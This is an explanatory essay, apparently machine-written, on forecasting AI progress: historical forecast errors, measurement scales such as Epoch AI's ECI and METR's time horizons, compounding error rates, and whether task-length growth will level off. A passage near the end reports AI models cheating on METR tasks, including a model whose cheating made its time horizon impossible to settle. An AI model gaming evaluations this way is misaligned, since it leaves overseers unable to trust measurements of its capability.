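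Both methods were too pessimistic, however. Their median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so past rates of progress were no longer a good guide. They also warn against concluding that models always beat experts. Six related technologies over at most ten years are a small sample, and a single wave of policy may have made several of them cheaper.

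Other energy forecasts also underestimated how fast costs would fall. The 163 leading wind experts surveyed in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) expected significant cost reductions, but costs fell even faster over the next five years. The large models that climate researchers use did much worse on solar power. According to Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, they assumed that its cost would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but it actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates amount to total declines of 23% and 80%.

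Experts sometimes overestimate progress too, so it would be a mistake to correct their forecasts by assuming they always underestimate it. Farmer and Lafond point out that, for several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Experts may be more useful if they describe a technology instead of guessing its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When its developers checked the method on solar and wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

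### The solar forecasts

The best-known case of a trend predicting better than experts is solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, projected between 1998 and 2010 that solar capacity would grow by 16–32% a year, according to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017). Growth actually averaged 38% a year. Over a decade, capacity grows almost sixfold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Even Greenpeace, which supports solar power, wrongly expected growth to slow to 24–32%. The IEA and Greenpeace both forecast exponential growth, but at too low a rate.

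Later Outlooks also changed the shape of the projected growth. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra graphed the agency's successive projections for annual installations. Each projection started from the latest, higher figure and then stayed roughly flat, implying linear growth in total capacity, while actual installations kept rising. In the 2018 edition's main scenario, annual installations even declined until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

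In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency gave reasons to doubt that solar would keep growing exponentially. Annual installations had been growing by 27% a year and reached 97 gigawatts (GW) in 2017. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, but the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India added up to only about 70 GW a year. Solar power also becomes less valuable as more of it arrives at midday. And falling costs don't guarantee growth, since annual onshore wind installations had dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 while wind power kept getting cheaper.

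The article allows an unusually direct test because it gives both an exponential forecast and a competing view of the same quantity. The table compares the two, with a baseline in which installations stay at the 2017 level. The actual figure for 2020 comes from PV Tech, a solar trade publication, and the 2024 figure comes from a column in pv magazine.

| Year | Flat at the 2017 level | Growing 27% a year | Actual |
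|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 GW | 97 GW | 97 GW |
| 2020 | 97 GW | about 200 GW | about 135 GW |
| 2024 | 97 GW | about 520 GW | 593 GW |

In 2020 the result was inconclusive. The flat forecast was 28% too low and the exponential forecast was almost 50% too high. In 2024 the exponential forecast was 13% too low, while the flat forecast was too low by a factor of six. Sources count solar capacity slightly differently, but those differences are too small to explain a sixfold error.

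The IEA's defence is that its scenarios work out what would follow from certain policies, without predicting that governments will stick to them. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the main scenario assumed governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. If governments then do more, a projection that turns out too low is not strictly an error.

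Koomey doubts that installations would stay flat even under constant policy. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so twenty years at 100 GW a year would make them much cheaper, which should lead people to buy more. If policy had caused the earlier growth, it's also unclear why keeping the same policies would end it. The constant-policy defence also doesn't cover the IEA's separate market reports, which were forecasts. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that after a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA forecast 148 GW, 134 GW and 131 GW for the next three years.

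Commercial firms that published forecasts rather than scenarios also underestimated solar growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projected that annual solar installations would peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech. That was about a fifth of the actual figure for 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF also acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or significantly below it.

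The same IEA forecasters' projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to a review of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who favour a fully renewable energy system, describe the review in pv magazine. Demand grows slowly, so a forecaster can get the shape of the curve wrong and still be close after ten years, as with beer. The agency's good record on energy demand was therefore no guide to how well it would forecast solar.

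### Trends that slowed or stopped

For airspeed records, by contrast, trend extrapolation eventually failed. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes how jets took over as propeller aircraft neared their limits, and the record kept rising through three or four generations of technology. Kurzweil relies on this pattern. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough commercial or political reason to build the next generation.

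The American SR-71 spy plane set the current jet speed record in 1976. Had the record doubled every 25 years since then, it would now be about 14,000 km/h. A forecaster who predicted "no change" every year, as the IEA more or less did for solar, would have been right for half a century. Flat forecasts can therefore be reasonable, but the IEA made them for a technology that was still getting cheaper with every doubling of production, and kept making them after several had failed.

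Alexander concludes that every exponential must eventually level off, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses it. A forecaster who predicts a ceiling should be able to say what causes it. For airspeed, an engineer could have calculated the limits of the engines and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for better ones. When nobody understands a trend, he assumes by default that it will continue for about as long as it already has.

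Trends can also slow without stopping. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years. S-shaped curves also fit the history of chips. Extrapolating the yearly doubling for ten years would have predicted a 1,024-fold gain, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain. Both forecasts are exponential, but they differ by much more than most people's linear guess would differ from a slow exponential.

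### How often does progress jump?

A trend can also fail because progress suddenly jumps ahead of it. AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for such jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so if a quantity that has been growing by 2% a year doubles overnight, that is a jump of 35 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 technological trends, which included ten clear jumps of more than a century and five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) counts 53 events in all that were smaller or less certain than those ten.

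Some trends jumped repeatedly and others never did, so finding 15 clear jumps across 37 trends does not mean that about 40% of technologies jump. The speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic had at least seven jumps of more than ten years, two of them of more than a century, according to AI Impacts. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but US deaths from the disease show no jump of even ten years.

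The sample was also far from random. AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. People who are asked for examples of sudden breakthroughs will name the most sudden ones they know. The group says it did not try to estimate how often arbitrary trends jump. Several of the jumps share a trend, so about 40% may be too high even for this list, and the rate for ordinary technologies is probably much lower.

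### Using these records to forecast AI

The best argument for extrapolating AI trends is that extrapolation has worked, with errors of known size, for other technologies that the forecaster understood no better than we understand AI. Farmer and Lafond used no information about how transistors or plastics work in their forecasts. So a constant growth rate is a reasonable starting point, and anyone who predicts a slowdown or an acceleration should explain what will cause it.

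The margin of error should be very wide, though. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The size of the shocks, s, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale. METR's doubling time of 196 days corresponds to a rate of about 1.3, which would make s about 1. With six years of data, the formula for forecast error gives a typical error of a factor of five only two years ahead. The trend predicts a 13-fold rise by then, so the typical range would run from about 2.6-fold to nearly 70-fold. Someone who expected the latest year's gain to repeat in each of the two years would predict a rise of about 2.5-fold, just below that range.

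This calculation is rough because it applies a pattern in production costs to a test of AI systems, and because METR's trend is faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's data (the fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84). If AI measurements scatter less around their trend than this pattern suggests, forecasters can use a narrower margin. The calculation is still a useful check on forecasts that extend the trend several years and give a date without a range.

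The historical error rates are probably too low as well, because the databases over-represent technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes a product that failed after five. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power. They chose those 13 using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

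The sample is also less varied than it looks, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records stop in 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Many of these chemicals are made from oil, whose price rose sharply in 1973, so the records end just before the event most likely to have broken those trends.

AI is subject to a similar selection effect, because forecasters are drawn to it by how quickly it has improved. Its past growth may therefore include some good luck that won't continue. The famous examples are also selected for being unusual. People retell the story of the solar forecasts because the experts were so wrong, and that of airspeed because the record stopped rising so abruptly. A typical technology probably resembles neither.

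The survey of jumps is harder to apply to AI because it measures each jump in years of progress at the technology's previous rate. If a capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain. A sudden fourfold gain would astonish AI researchers, but it would count as only eight months of progress. The survey's counts of ten-year jumps therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI will beat its trend by an amount that matters.

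All of these comparisons also depend on a unit that stays the same over time. Farmer and Lafond give electricity as a good example, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in any decade. They give television sets as a bad one, since sets have improved so much that a modern one is hardly the same product, but they had to use television prices anyway. AI capability is more like television sets in this respect, and it also has no price.

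## Does the answer depend on how AI capability is measured?

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct one, and the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on which unit they choose.

Something similar happens with sound. If an amplifier's output rises by 10 decibels every year, its growth is linear in decibels but exponential in watts. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each extra 10 decibels means ten times the power.

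Anyone can rescale a quantity that keeps rising so that its growth is linear or exponential. Suppose a capability score goes 3, 4, 9, 11 over four years. Relabeling those levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the growth linear, and relabeling them 1, 2, 4 and 8 makes it exponential. Both new scales still rank every AI system in the same order. The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is therefore untestable until the person making it gives a reason for preferring one scale.

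### What kind of scale does "exponential" need?

An ordinal scale only ranks things, so it can support the claim that this year's model is better than last year's. A claim of linear growth needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. A claim of exponential growth normally needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius is an interval scale without a true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the increase from 10°C to 20°C is about 3.5%.

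Percentage growth depends on where the scale's zero is. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step. If we move the zero so that every value rises by 100, the series becomes 101, 102, 104, 108, and the growth rates are roughly 1%, 2% and 4%. The gains still double, from 1 to 2 to 4, so an interval scale is enough to tell this series from a straight line, but an ordinal scale is not.

### Percentage scores and Elo ratings

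A percentage score is a good ratio scale for the number of questions a model answers correctly but a poor one for the model's ability, because models of different ability can get similar scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

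As scores approach 100%, steady progress can also look like a slowdown. Suppose a model scores 90%, its successor 95% and the next one 97.5%. The second gain is half the first, but the error rate halves each time, and the odds of a correct answer slightly more than double at each step, from 9 to 1, to 19 to 1, to 39 to 1.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the ceiling by comparing competitors with each other. The chance that player A beats player B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

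P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a player gains 100 points every year, her rating grows linearly, but her odds against an opponent whose rating stays the same grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year.

In chess, the odds of winning are a reasonable measure of skill because winning is the aim, but most work isn't a contest. If judges prefer one model's code to another's in 999 of 1,000 comparisons, the odds are 999 to 1, even if the preferred code is only slightly better each time.

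### One formula behind two trends

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, rises linearly and METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but they come from almost the same formula. For the ECI, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to get from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

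This is an item-response model, a tool that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. The estimation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes has no effect either. Percentage differences in capability are therefore meaningless, because they depend on where zero is placed. On the original paper's scale, which put zero at WinoGrande's difficulty, GPT-5's capability was 2.65 and that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.81, a difference of 46%. On the current scale, the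 values are 150 and 130, a difference of 15%.

It is harder to settle whether the ECI is a true interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the first unit of capability above the benchmark's difficulty raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, the second to 88% and the third to 95%, so the formula counts gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points as equal. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

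A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. If Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding could gain points without changing. This is one reason people disagree about whether a speed-up in 2024 was real.

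METR's formula is in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time skilled people take to do the task, h is the AI agent's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope estimated for each agent. If we write C for log h and D for log t, we get the ECI formula, except that the slope varies by agent rather than by benchmark. The paper compares the method to item response theory. The main difference from the ECI is that METR bases a task's difficulty on human working times, while Epoch AI infers it from the AI systems' scores.

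The two trends differ mostly because of what each organisation publishes. Epoch AI publishes C, while METR publishes h, the exponential of its version of C. If METR published the logarithm of h instead, its exponential trend would be a straight line on an ordinary graph. If Epoch AI published a figure that doubled with every 5 points of ECI, the rough exchange rate when the index launched, its straight line would become an exponential. GPT-5's figure would then be 16 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

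*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked how well the two scales line up and arrived at

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

on the paper's original scale. The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. One unit of C multiplies the time horizon by about 40. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, which is enough to multiply the time horizon by 7.6 a year, or to double it about every four months.

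### Is a minute a unit of capability?

The same conversion happens in METR's results. A model's time horizon doubles for roughly every six percentage points it gains in raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks it completes. This rate follows from the range of task lengths. In the original set, the shortest tasks took people one second and the longest took 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of them, so a model that handles tasks twice as long should complete about another 6% of the set.

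A plot of the raw scores could therefore show steady, fairly modest progress. The exponential depends partly on the choice of measure, but also on the finding that AI success falls fairly regularly as the logarithm of the time people need for a task rises. In METR's paper, that relationship accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks. If the time people needed had been unrelated to which tasks AI systems found hard, a higher raw score would not have meant that the systems could do longer tasks.

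Treating minutes as units of capability has strange consequences, though. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes (slightly revised from the earlier estimate), and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. The upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% time horizon, the upgrade was only about 40% as big as all earlier progress, and both estimates have wide margins of error. But if a quantity keeps doubling, a single upgrade will eventually add more than all earlier progress combined.

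The Opus example seems absurd because most people don't think that adding an hour to a five-hour time horizon is the same improvement as adding an hour to a time horizon of zero. A bank deposit that did the same would not seem absurd, because the first pound is worth as much as the millionth. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is about 1.3 doublings, which is large for one release but believable.

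Human working times raise a similar doubt, because the length of a task depends on the kind of worker who does it. When METR gave some problems from its own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5–18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A half-hour job for a maintainer could therefore take a contractor a full day, but few people would conclude that the maintainer was 18 times as capable.

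Still, hours have properties that ECI points lack. Zero hours means no time, every hour is the same length, and two consecutive four-hour jobs make eight hours of work. Employers also pay for hours. It is therefore meaningful to say that AI systems can complete tasks twice as long, even if saying that they are twice as capable has no clear meaning.

### How small gains compound

Task length can also reveal improvements that a percentage score almost hides. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. To find the length the system completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

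n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising p from 99% to 99.5%, a gain of half a percentage point, doubles the length n. When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate, 1 − p, doubles n.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. To complete 50-step tasks half the time, a system needs to get 98.6% of its steps right. It needs 99.3% for 100-step tasks and 99.7% for 200-step tasks, so each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy.

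The formula shows how a flattening score and an exponentially growing task length can describe the same progress. It doesn't explain why developers should be able to halve the error rate on a regular schedule. If the halvings start to take longer, the growth in task length slows too, so exponential growth in length depends on an exponential decline in errors.

The formula also assumes that the system never repairs a mistake. If the system catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step becomes a fatal error rate of 0.1%, and the length rises from 69 steps to 693. METR staff read samples of failed runs and found signs that newer models recover better. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later model. The o1 failures also came from harder tasks.

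### Testing long tasks directly

Sinha and colleagues tested what happens when a simple task gets longer. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had the plan and knowledge they needed, so the experiment isolated their ability to carry out the steps.

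All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the 15th turn, even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant 99% success rate per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models generally lasted more turns without a mistake, even though smaller ones could already do a single step.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy per step dropped as the task went on. The length of the record of earlier turns might have caused the drop, or the models' own mistakes in that record might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record with one containing a chosen proportion of errors. With an error-free record, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose.

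Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models could also handle far more steps at once. In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that answered without written reasoning failed beyond about six words.

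If we assume a constant success rate per step, GPT-5's result implies a rate of about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

Adding up numbers is very different from running a software project, and an ordinary calculator can do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The experiments also compare models from roughly the same period, so they show that small gains can compound, but not how fast error rates fall over time.

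### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's tasks, but measured their length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

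The model predicts that the time horizon at 80% reliability should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

If the failure rate halves every seven months, the time horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months. This fits *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reports doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Requiring a higher success rate lowers the trend without changing its shape.

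Other details fit a constant failure rate less well. The same paper found that models' 80% time horizons were generally 4–6 times shorter than their 50% ones, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three times. People completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a constant failure rate they should also have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

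In early 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves and found that the apparent failure rate declined during a task, especially for humans. Ord then concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes both analyses and argues that METR's success curves cannot support that conclusion.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which can make an agent look as though it becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It will complete about 56% of 20-minute tasks. An agent with that same success rate but a single constant failure rate would complete about 10% of 80-minute tasks. This agent completes about 29%, nearly all of them from the easier half, although its failure rate never changes during any individual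 task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao used repeated runs to try to separate the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed only as often as chance predicts. If some tasks are much easier, the runs will agree more often. Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data that any model's failure rate declines within tasks. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested that failure rates rise.

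Rising rates would be consistent with the running-total experiment, where errors led to more errors. But Zhao's result depends on assumptions that researchers cannot check with the data. None of the ten leading models in METR's newer dataset showed it clearly when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The same pattern could also appear if difficulty grows faster than human working time. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths.

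The answer makes little difference to the 50% trend, but it matters a lot to anyone who needs reliability. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% time horizon of about nine minutes. METR's formula with a slope of 0.8, a value Zhao uses for illustration, implies about two minutes.

### Apparent jumps

The expression pⁿ also explains how smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump on a graph of correct answers. Suppose a maths question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. The chance of a completely correct answer is 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 80%, and 90% when p is 99%.

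Around 2022, researchers reported many such leaps as language models grew larger, and called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these leaps came from the choice of metric. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements.

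However, Du, Zeng and colleagues later found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tests stayed near the level of guessing until a model became good enough at predicting text, even on smoother metrics. All-or-nothing scores can also reflect practical value. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so a model becomes useful to her only once it gets the whole total right. Forecasters can better predict when that will happen by giving partial credit, but the all-or-nothing score is better for deciding whether to use the model.

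### Claims that survive relabelling

Some claims stay true however we rescale the capability axis, because they depend only on order and dates. In the earlier example, the exponential forecast has AI systems completing 16-hour tasks at month 16, while the linear forecast, which adds 15 minutes a month, has them doing so at month 60. The two forecasts would still be 44 months apart if we wrote 16 hours as "960 minutes", took its logarithm or renamed it "level 7".

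The same is true of how many months one developer trails another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a lag of about four months at 0.55 units a year. Relabelling the scale would change both numbers. But as long as the ranking stays the same, the leader still passed the follower's current level on the same date, so the lag in months doesn't change.

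We cannot tell from dates alone whether progress is speeding up. If AI systems first complete one task in 2025, a harder one in 2027 and a still harder one in 2028, the second gap is shorter, but perhaps the last two tasks were closer in difficulty. We would need an interval scale again to rule that out. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming the tasks in advance and giving a date for each under both the exponential forecast and the baseline.

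Forecasters also need to name a success rate. According to Ord's constant-failure model, if the time horizon doubles every seven months, an AI agent that completes a task half the time is almost four years from completing it 99% of the time. If it doubles every four months, the wait is about two years.

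## Does the length of tasks AI can complete fit an exponential or a curve that levels off?

The time horizon of the best AI systems, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, was still rising roughly exponentially in late 2026. The best-known attempt to show it levelling off, at a ceiling that works out to about three and a half hours, had already failed. A higher ceiling is still possible, because a logistic curve stays close to an exponential until it has covered much of the distance to its ceiling, and METR's measurements are too rough to reveal the difference early.

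### METR's measurements from 2025 to late 2026

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, covered models released between early 2019 and March 2025. It reports that an exponential fitted their time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any steadily rising curve would account for most of the variation when horizons rise from about 2 seconds to about an hour, or nearly 11 doublings.

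The tasks behind those first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As AI systems became able to complete tasks of nearly that length, METR needed harder ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also removed some flawed tasks.

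The new task set changed the measured pace of progress even though the AI systems were the same. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The error ranges also narrowed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval went from 1.8–20.4 hours to 2.7–10.4 hours.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The table gives the corrected figures for recent models, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

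| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

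Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, and it found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal took both figures from the news site The Information, so they are best treated as approximate. They also apply only to tasks with checkable answers, since the models did much worse when the work required judgement.

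The new figures agree reasonably well with the old ones. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week in a little over six months. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6.

### The shortage of long tasks

To estimate a system's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system completes and longer ones that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, whose author works at METR, reports that METR's set contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR described Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", although the fitted curve gives 17.4 hours.

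Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR first published its corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of the previous few months could be real or a statistical artefact.

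A single noisy result can determine whether progress seems to plateau. Without Opus 4.6, the leading results from December 2025 to March 2026 would have been 5.9, 6.4 and 5.7 hours. An observer in March could have concluded that progress had stalled at about six hours, but in April Mythos Preview reached roughly three times that.

METR also has few measured human times for its longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, thought that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest. For the rest, METR relies on estimates. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

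Random errors in the estimates of task length would mostly add noise, but a consistent bias could change the shape of the trend. If METR overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of two and got the short ones right, a system with a true time horizon of 6 hours would appear to have one of 12 hours. The trend could then look exponential even though the true time horizon had started to level off. If METR underestimated the long tasks, the trend could appear to slow when it hadn't.

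Cheating creates a similar problem. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the runs its scoring had marked as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Depending on the scoring rule, the model's result could be evidence of a plateau or of explosive growth: its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

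### Why levelling off is hard to see early

A logistic curve with a ceiling K follows the equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Let f be the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached, so that f = A/K. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k(1 − f)

The curve starts out growing at rate k. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 10%, and when it reaches half its ceiling, by half.

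To see how far the curve has dropped below an exponential, we need the solution of the equation, where t₀ is the date of the inflection point:

A = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, this is almost identical to the exponential E = Ke^(k(t − t₀)). If we extend that exponential and divide the logistic curve by it, we get

A/E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − f

When a logistic curve has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, it is lower by that same fraction than an exponential extended from its early growth. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, and even at the inflection point the two differ only by a factor of two. The table applies this to a time horizon that initially doubles every four months.

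| Share of ceiling reached | Months before or after inflection | Current doubling time | Exponential forecast divided by actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 before | 4.4 months | 1.1 |
| 25% | 6 before | 5.3 months | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8 months | 2 |
| 75% | 6 after | 16 months | 4 |
| 90% | 13 after | 40 months | 10 |

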